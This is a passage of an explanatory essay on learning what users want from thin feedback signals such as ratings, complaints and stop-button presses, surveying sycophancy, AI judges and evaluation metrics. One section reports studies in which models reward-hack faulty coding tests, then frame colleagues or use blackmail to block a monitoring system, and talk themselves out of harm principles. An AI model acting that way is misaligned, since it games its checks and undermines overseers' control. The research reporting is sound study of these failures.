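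Meta's two teams therefore treated the same kind of signal differently. Han and colleagues kept it as a reward with a small weight, while Nie and colleagues excluded it from the reward. But public accounts lag behind practice. Even the March 2026 account covers models released only up to April 2025, and OpenAI's statements date from the weeks around its rollback.

### Users or annotators

The main argument for using ratings anyway is that they come from the system's users. Annotators follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgments may not reflect what everyday users care about. An annotator reading about a broken dishwasher also can't report whether the suggested repair worked.

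Annotators also often disagree with each other. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model on pairs of responses that three annotators had each judged. After training, the model matched one randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, barely up from 59% before. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised its accuracy from 67% to 71%.

Researchers who leave users out of their studies may misjudge what counts as flattery. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for measuring sycophancy and found that none of the studies measured how people perceive it.

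Annotators do have one clear advantage over users. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answers, so it can't tailor them to that person's weaknesses. Users, however, reveal a great deal about themselves during a conversation.

Companies could also replace both groups with a language model as judge, but Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give a reason to keep listening to users. They collected complaints and corrections that people typed in real conversations and had two models revise the criticised answers, with and without seeing the comment. They did the same with answers in which they had planted errors.

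| Answers revised | Model | Problem fixed without the comment | Problem fixed with the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% |
| Deliberate errors | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Deliberate errors | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |

A strong language model then compared the two revisions of each answer. In the real conversations, it tended to pick the revision written without the comment. Even when only the revision written with the comment had fixed the problem, it picked that one 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A language model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's, so the figures for deliberate errors are more reliable.

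These users explained what was wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't do. The researchers had to discard about half of the comments because they didn't apply to everyone, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. If the users had only given a thumbs-down, nobody could have told which ratings to discard.

Ratings are probably more useful for detecting problems than as a training reward. A thumbs-down can help by prompting an engineer to read the conversation, even if it is a poor guide to what the model should do instead. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was monitoring over the weekend when it realised the GPT-4o update had gone wrong.

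### The same reward, a different lesson

What a model learns from a reward also depends on the instructions it was given for the task. Suppose a coding task has a faulty test, and the model gets full marks by exploiting the fault, which is known as *reward hacking*. The model could learn to cheat whenever it can, or only to do what this task called for.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a model that habitually cheats would exploit the fault 90% of the time, whatever the instructions, while a model that follows instructions would exploit it 90% of the time if they allowed it and 5% if they didn't. An exploit then multiplies the odds that the model is a habitual cheater by 18 if the instructions didn't allow it, and leaves the odds unchanged if they did. The results of training can follow a similar pattern, though training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule.

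Wichers and colleagues (2025) and Tan and colleagues (2025) both used this, in separate papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or excuses the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. Wichers and colleagues report that this reduced reward hacking, sycophancy and toxic language. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time while the instruction was in place, and almost never after it was removed.

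Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether the instruction also changes what else a model learns. They gave 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests to Llama 3.3 70B, which could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. In some runs the model never learned to cheat, and it behaved no worse elsewhere. When it did learn, it ended up cheating almost every time and also behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as ones where it could frame a colleague or use blackmail to block a new monitoring system. When the training instructions said that reward hacking counted as "aligned behavior in this case", the models still learned to cheat, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. An earlier study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same benefit, though Jose and Stastny note that a third group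 found none in the models it tested.

The permission seems to work only if it is given alongside the reward. Jose and Stastny also tried giving it in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then expressed approval of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after the same training on faulty tests, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had seen neither the documents nor the instruction.

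Teaching a model good values in advance also has limits. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow written principles that included avoiding harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of this second stage, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model given the same reward training. By 120 steps the two were about level. In 92% of the harmful answers from the model taught the principles, the written reasoning included a claim that the principles didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model.

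Some of the earlier teaching survived outside the behaviour the reward targeted. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for cheating on coding tasks. The models with principles learned to cheat there too, but on a different set of written tasks they still cheated about half as often as the original model.

The rewards in these experiments came from tests and automated judges, not from users. If the method also works with user ratings, a company could train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings while telling the model that this particular user wants flattery, then leave out that instruction once the model is in use. But Tan and colleagues found that models that looked normal by default misbehaved again when told "You are evil", and to some degree even when told that they write insecure code. An anxious user's request for reassurance might closely resemble the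 training instruction, so the flattery could return for the people most easily influenced by it.

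## How to test whether a signal was read correctly

The delivery robot's log records when and where its operator pressed stop, but not why, so an engineer has nothing to compare the robot's conclusion about the reason with. It is much easier to check whether the robot can predict the next press.

A robot can pass that check without working out what the operator wants. Suppose the operator is bothered by noise outside meeting rooms, and most meetings are in the morning. A robot that has learned to expect button presses before noon will predict many of them but still be unable to identify what to change. In Milli and Dragan's example, the model that predicted behaviour better was worse at inferring the goal.

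Counting how often the robot identifies the right goal is better, but it can also mislead. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kim, Ballyk and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that decode a person's intended target from noisy signals, such as brain activity, so that a robot can act on it. Because the robot combines many readings, it matters which goals the decoder confuses as well as how often it confuses them.

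Suppose an operator has one of four complaints (rug, speed, wrong room or noise), and two robots each guess the right one half the time from a single signal. The first robot spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three complaints. The second confuses rug only with speed, and wrong room only with noise. After enough signals, the first robot will work out the complaint, because the right answer comes up three times as often as any other. The second never will, because a rug complaint and a speed complaint produce the same mixture of guesses.

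Write *C*ᵢₘ for the probability that the robot guesses *m* when the true goal is *i*. Kim and colleagues measure how easily the robot can tell goals *i* and *j* apart by their *Chernoff information*,

Γᵢⱼ = −log min over *s* of Σₘ *C*ᵢₘ^(1−*s*) *C*ⱼₘ^*s*, with *s* between 0 and 1,

which is zero when the two goals produce identical guesses. If the readings are independent and the robot always acts on the likeliest goal, the average number of steps it spends on a wrong goal is at most

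(1/*K*) Σ 1/(e^Γᵢⱼ − 1),

where *K* is the number of goals and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different goals. For the first robot this comes to about 31 steps, however long it runs. For the second there is no limit, and it goes on choosing the wrong goal half the time.

In a simulation with four goals, five decoders that were all 50% accurate had total regrets between 22.7 and 162.6 after 600 steps. Kim and colleagues also found two decoders of one person's brain signals that were equally accurate on one set of trials but differed almost tenfold in regret on another. Their accuracies on the second set were 48.3% and 34.7%, so accuracy may explain some of that difference in regret. When all the decoders used the same kind of signal, accuracy explained most of the differences in regret.

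### Operators invented for the purpose

Because an operator's goal is hidden, an engineer can test the robot with a simulated operator. The engineer writes down a reward function, generates button presses from it, and gives the robot only the presses. The engineer can then compare the robot's conclusion with the original reward function in several ways.

Regret is the most practical measure, but it counts only the mistakes that affect behaviour in the places tested. A robot with badly wrong beliefs about staircases will show no regret from them when tested in a building without stairs. Averages can also hide rare, large losses. In the choice-set experiments, the median regret was zero, but the worst loss was 24.7.

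*Calibration* compares the robot's confidence with how often it is right. After the press on the rug, the robot gave a 46.5% probability that the rug was the reason. If the robot is well calibrated, the rug will be the reason for about 465 of every 1,000 such presses. If the rug is the reason for only 300, the robot is overestimating how often these presses are about the rug. Naming the wrong reason more than half the time isn't necessarily a fault, because a robot with the same evidence and correct probabilities couldn't do better.

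A robot that ignores presses and always assigns the rug its prior probability of 10% can also be well calibrated, averaged over all crossings. Engineers therefore also need a score that rewards informative answers, such as −log₂ of the probability the robot gave to the true reason, where lower is better. On average, a robot that uses the press properly scores just under 0.2 bits lower per crossing than one that repeats its prior. This difference equals the amount of information the button carries about the goal.

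The third approach is to measure the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. Comparing their weights one by one doesn't work, because reward functions that look different can favour the same behaviour. Doubling every weight leaves the best route unchanged. So does *shaping*, which pays the robot early for making progress and takes the same amount back later. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. As *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) sets it out, EPIC first puts each reward function *r* into a standard form,

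C(*r*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ *r*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *r*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ *r*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)],

where the capitals *S*, *A* and *S*′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Equivalent reward functions are at distance 0, unrelated ones at 0.71 and exact opposites at 1. The 2020 paper proves that a small distance limits regret, and finds that the distance predicts how well policies do even in environments the learner has never seen.

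The result depends on which steps are sampled. Suppose the operator minds only driving on rugs, but the robot has concluded that they mind rugs and speed equally. If the four combinations of fast or slow driving on or off rugs appear equally often in the sample, the correlation is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38. If the robot always drives fast on rugs and slow elsewhere in the sample, the distance is 0, so the test misses the mistake.

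Simulated operators are also more orderly than real ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024 that found fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors. The paper's own method learns from ratings but uses only their order, so a clip rated 4 should score higher than one rated 3, by any amount.

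Eight people each gave 100 ratings to clips of a simulated robot, in one or both of two tasks. They chose how many rating levels to use, and the number ranged from 4 to 12. Some used a level only once, and people often gave different ratings to clips whose official task scores were nearly equal. A program also produced simulated ratings, which had neither irregularity because it computed them from the official score. Still, robots trained on the human ratings performed about as well as those trained on the simulated ones.

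That is some reassurance for anyone who tests with simulations, but Kharyal and colleagues also measured performance with the official score. If a participant marked down movements that were successful but jerky, a robot that learned to move smoothly would not score higher for it.

### Real people with a secret goal

A researcher can also give a real person a goal and hide it from the system. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) did this with a game in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. A person and a language model that can process images both see ten abstract shapes, but only the person knows which three to five are the targets. The person describes the targets in writing, the model selects shapes, and the pair has 20 turns to reach exactly the right set.

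People's replies often show how the last selection went, for instance "good" or "try again". Chen and colleagues had the original model classify each reply as positive or negative, then trained the player on the selections that drew positive replies. Over six rounds, its win rate rose from 31% to 82%. Although the replies were free text, the training used only their positive or negative labels, which carry no more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

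The players might simply have become better at explaining shapes to a machine. To check, Chen and colleagues brought back the untrained model in the last round, and it won 33% of its games, about the same as at the start. They also had other people judge from the replies whether the player was satisfied, and fewer than one in ten of the replies that the model had counted as positive were really negative. A comparison with human pairs was needed to tell whether the model misread the descriptions or the descriptions contained too little information. Human pairs won every game, so the descriptions must have contained enough to find the targets.

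### Asking for the reason

Many operators have a goal and will sometimes explain it. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared inferred and stated reasons for users' ratings of AI overviews, the generated summaries at the top of a search results page. A commercial search engine asked users to rate an overview from 1 to 5 and tick their reasons, such as "relevant" or "too verbose". A language model received the query, the overview and a record of what the user did, including how long they viewed the overview, which results they opened and what they searched for next. It interpreted each action and then predicted the rating.

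The actions were ambiguous. In ordinary search, a long stay on a web page usually means that the user found something useful. When the page appeared below an AI overview, a long stay could also mean that the overview hadn't answered the question. In one case, a user searched for "Conference poster layout", viewed the overview for 42.6 seconds and then searched for a two-column poster and a colour scheme. One version of the model inferred that the overview wasn't what the user wanted, but the user had ticked "too verbose" and left "not what I wanted" blank.

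Over 1,318 test searches, the best version predicted ratings that had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ones and missed by 1.08 points on average. It found at least one of the user's reasons in 50.2% of cases. A stricter measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of reasons on both the predicted and actual lists by the number on either. If the robot infers rug and speed while the operator names speed and noise, the index is 1/3. The model's average was 19%.

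These figures cover both satisfied and dissatisfied users, and some of the matches may be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report how well guessing the most common reasons would score. A second language model also translated the first one's interpretations into the categories on the form. Still, a system that predicts ratings moderately well was wrong about the reasons much of the time, even though it had far more information than a single button press provides.

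Stated reasons aren't perfect either. Users could tick only what was on the form, and some of the Tesla drivers Nordhoff interviewed couldn't say why they had taken over. But when a user ticks "too verbose" and the system has inferred something else, the engineer at least has a specific disagreement to look into.

### Planting a fault

Researchers can also know what a complaint is about by planting the error themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took answers to 500 hard questions, mostly in mathematics, logic and programming, and had a language model damage each answer in four ways: swapping a cause with its effect, leaving out an essential detail, replacing a name or number, and reversing a piece of logic. The model also wrote three complaints about each error, as a hurried user might. The most detailed explained how to fix the answer, the next pointed to the problem, and the least detailed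 said little more than "wrong".

Two models then tried to repair the answers:

| Feedback | Larger model fixed the fault | Smaller model fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(For the smaller model, the paper's main text gives 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fullest kind, while its tables give the figures above.)

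Telling the models only "wrong" improved their answers about a third as much as full instructions did. The models must have found the fault themselves, so most of the information came from what they already knew, as with the robot that works out why its operator pressed stop. The benefit for the larger model is uncertain, because the two less detailed kinds of feedback were tested on only 400 answers, and its gain of 3.4 points is about 14 answers. When the fault was a reversed cause and effect, the larger model did slightly worse after "wrong" than with no feedback (79.6% against 84.8%). It may have changed something that was right, but with only about a hundred answers, the difference could also be chance.

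The models without feedback were also told to improve the answer. A chatbot that revises an answer after a thumbs-down has already used the signal to get most of the benefit shown in the top row. The second row measures only the added benefit of knowing that the answer definitely contains a mistake.

Every answer marked "wrong" in this experiment did contain a mistake, so the results show whether a model can use a correct complaint, but not whether it can recognise a mistaken one. A fuller test would also mark some correct answers "wrong" and count how many the model made worse.

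The planted faults also help explain why the AI judge so often picked the worse revision in real conversations. It preferred the original answer to the damaged one at least 96.6% of the time, but did much worse at comparing two repairs. When only the repair made with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge chose it 80.8% of the time for the smaller model's repairs but only 54.6% for the larger model's, where the remaining faults were harder.

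The AI judge seems to miss faults that a similar model can't fix without help. When the larger model judged the smaller one's repairs, it was right 87.7% of the time on faults fixed without feedback, and 72.2% on those fixed only with feedback. Revisions made without feedback also tended to improve tone and layout, which the judge rewarded. An AI judge may therefore be least able to recognize that a user's complaint helped when the complaint was most valuable.

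An earlier study by Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had less encouraging results. They collected the complaints and corrections in two large sets of chatbot conversations and tested whether using the content of this feedback could improve a model. It helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. They describe such feedback as a noisy learning signal. In one comparison, an automatic scorer gave higher scores to answers regenerated from scratch than to answers that took the complaint into account.

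Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute that preference to the scorer. This explanation is plausible for the comparison of rewritten answers, since they got the same preference in cases where they knew it was mistaken. It is less convincing for the difference between the benchmarks, because both rely on AI judges and the feedback still helped on one of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train a model on the feedback, although they expect their findings to carry over.

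The two results may be compatible. A complaint can be very useful for fixing the answer it refers to but a poor guide to answering other people, especially if about half of all complaints reflect the individual user's circumstances.

### What users do next

Most users never complain. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations with a popular Chinese AI assistant:

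| Sign | Times found |
|---|---|
| Repeated the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrased the request | 4,773 |
| Moved on too quickly to have read the answer | 756 |
| Complained | 199 |
| Dismissed the answer | 187 |
| Pressed dislike | 65 |

Users repeated or rephrased a request about 230 times as often as they pressed dislike. The researchers found such behavior with simple rules and had a language model check the matches. A user counted as moving on too quickly, for example, if they sent another message within 30 seconds and had spent less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. These signs are ambiguous, since somebody who repeats a request for a story may have liked the first one and want another.

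In one test, Hong, Zeng and colleagues had 26 language models classify 1,000 answers that had drawn positive reactions from users and 1,000 that had drawn negative ones. None of those models is among the latest today. The researchers also trained their own model on about 17,000 real reactions. The last column below shows the same results adjusted for traffic in which users dislike one answer in five.

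| Model | Liked answers recognised | Disliked answers recognised | Accuracy in the test | Accuracy if 20% are disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | 61.5% | 75.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.7% | 11.6% | 55.6% | 82.1% |
| Trained on reactions | 82.1% | 72.4% | 77.2% | 80.2% |

DeepSeek V3 misses nearly nine out of ten dissatisfied users, yet on that traffic it would look more accurate than the model trained on reactions. A program that labelled every answer as liked would score 80%. All 26 models recognised liked answers better than disliked ones, and a single accuracy figure would have hidden this.

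Of several ways to prompt the models, the only one that helped consistently was telling them to work out what kind of user they were dealing with before judging the answer. This raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average. Even the best model predicts only whether a user was pleased. The researchers acknowledge that a like or a dislike doesn't include the reason for it, so this is still closer to predicting the next press than to understanding why the user made it.

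A fall in complaints doesn't prove success either. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83% of the conversations ended right after the assistant's poor attempt to fix the problem. A company that counted only further complaints would have recorded most of those users as satisfied. Meta's measure was misleading in a similar way, since the rate of heart reactions rose while answers became less helpful.

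### A protocol

A researcher could combine these designs. For the delivery robot, they could recruit several dozen people and give each a card with a private goal, such as keeping the robot off rugs or slowing it down in crowds. One card should contain a complaint that the robot's model doesn't include, such as noise. Another should include an instruction to press stop once for no reason, to simulate a slip. Paying people according to how well the robot ends up meeting their goal gives them a reason to take it seriously.

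The test should then put the robot through every combination of the features on the cards: rugs or tiles, crowded or empty corridors, and high or low speed. Otherwise two different complaints could produce the same button presses.

The panel should vary too. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, written in 2022, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people use one of six kinds of control to guide a program that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. People who rated one result at a time on a slider went through more rounds than people who rated several side by side. People who had to rank every option without ties chose "I don't know" more often than those who could declare a tie. Some may have used it to mean "about the same", which a system could easily mistake for ignorance.

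A researcher who assigns people secret goals can directly check the assumptions behind a reading. On the panel with "less" and "stop", the robot assigned a 75% probability to "less" meaning "slow down", based on the assumption that people who want a halt press "less" a third of the time. The researcher can hand out cards with a halt as the goal and count how many people press "less". If half of them do, the probability should be 67%.

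Next comes a period without feedback, in places the robot hasn't seen. Suppose a card says that the robot goes too fast in crowds, and all the presses came on a crowded rug. The researcher sends the robot through ten crowded places and ten empty ones, half of each with rugs:

| What the robot learned | Slowed down needlessly | Failed to slow down | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% |
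| Slow down everywhere | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Slow down on rugs | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |

All three robots get the same overall score but need different fixes. The first under-reads the signal, the second over-reads it, and the third does both because it has picked the wrong feature. The researcher should count the two errors separately, because crawling through an empty corridor wastes a few seconds while speeding through a crowded one could injure somebody. The researcher should also count the robot's questions, since a robot could avoid both errors by asking about every corridor.

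The cards cover only the goals that the researcher thought of. Once the robot is at work, its makers can ask some operators, soon after they press stop, what was wrong, and let them answer in their own words. The makers should choose these presses at random, because asking only about the ones the robot was uncertain about would miss those it misread with high confidence.
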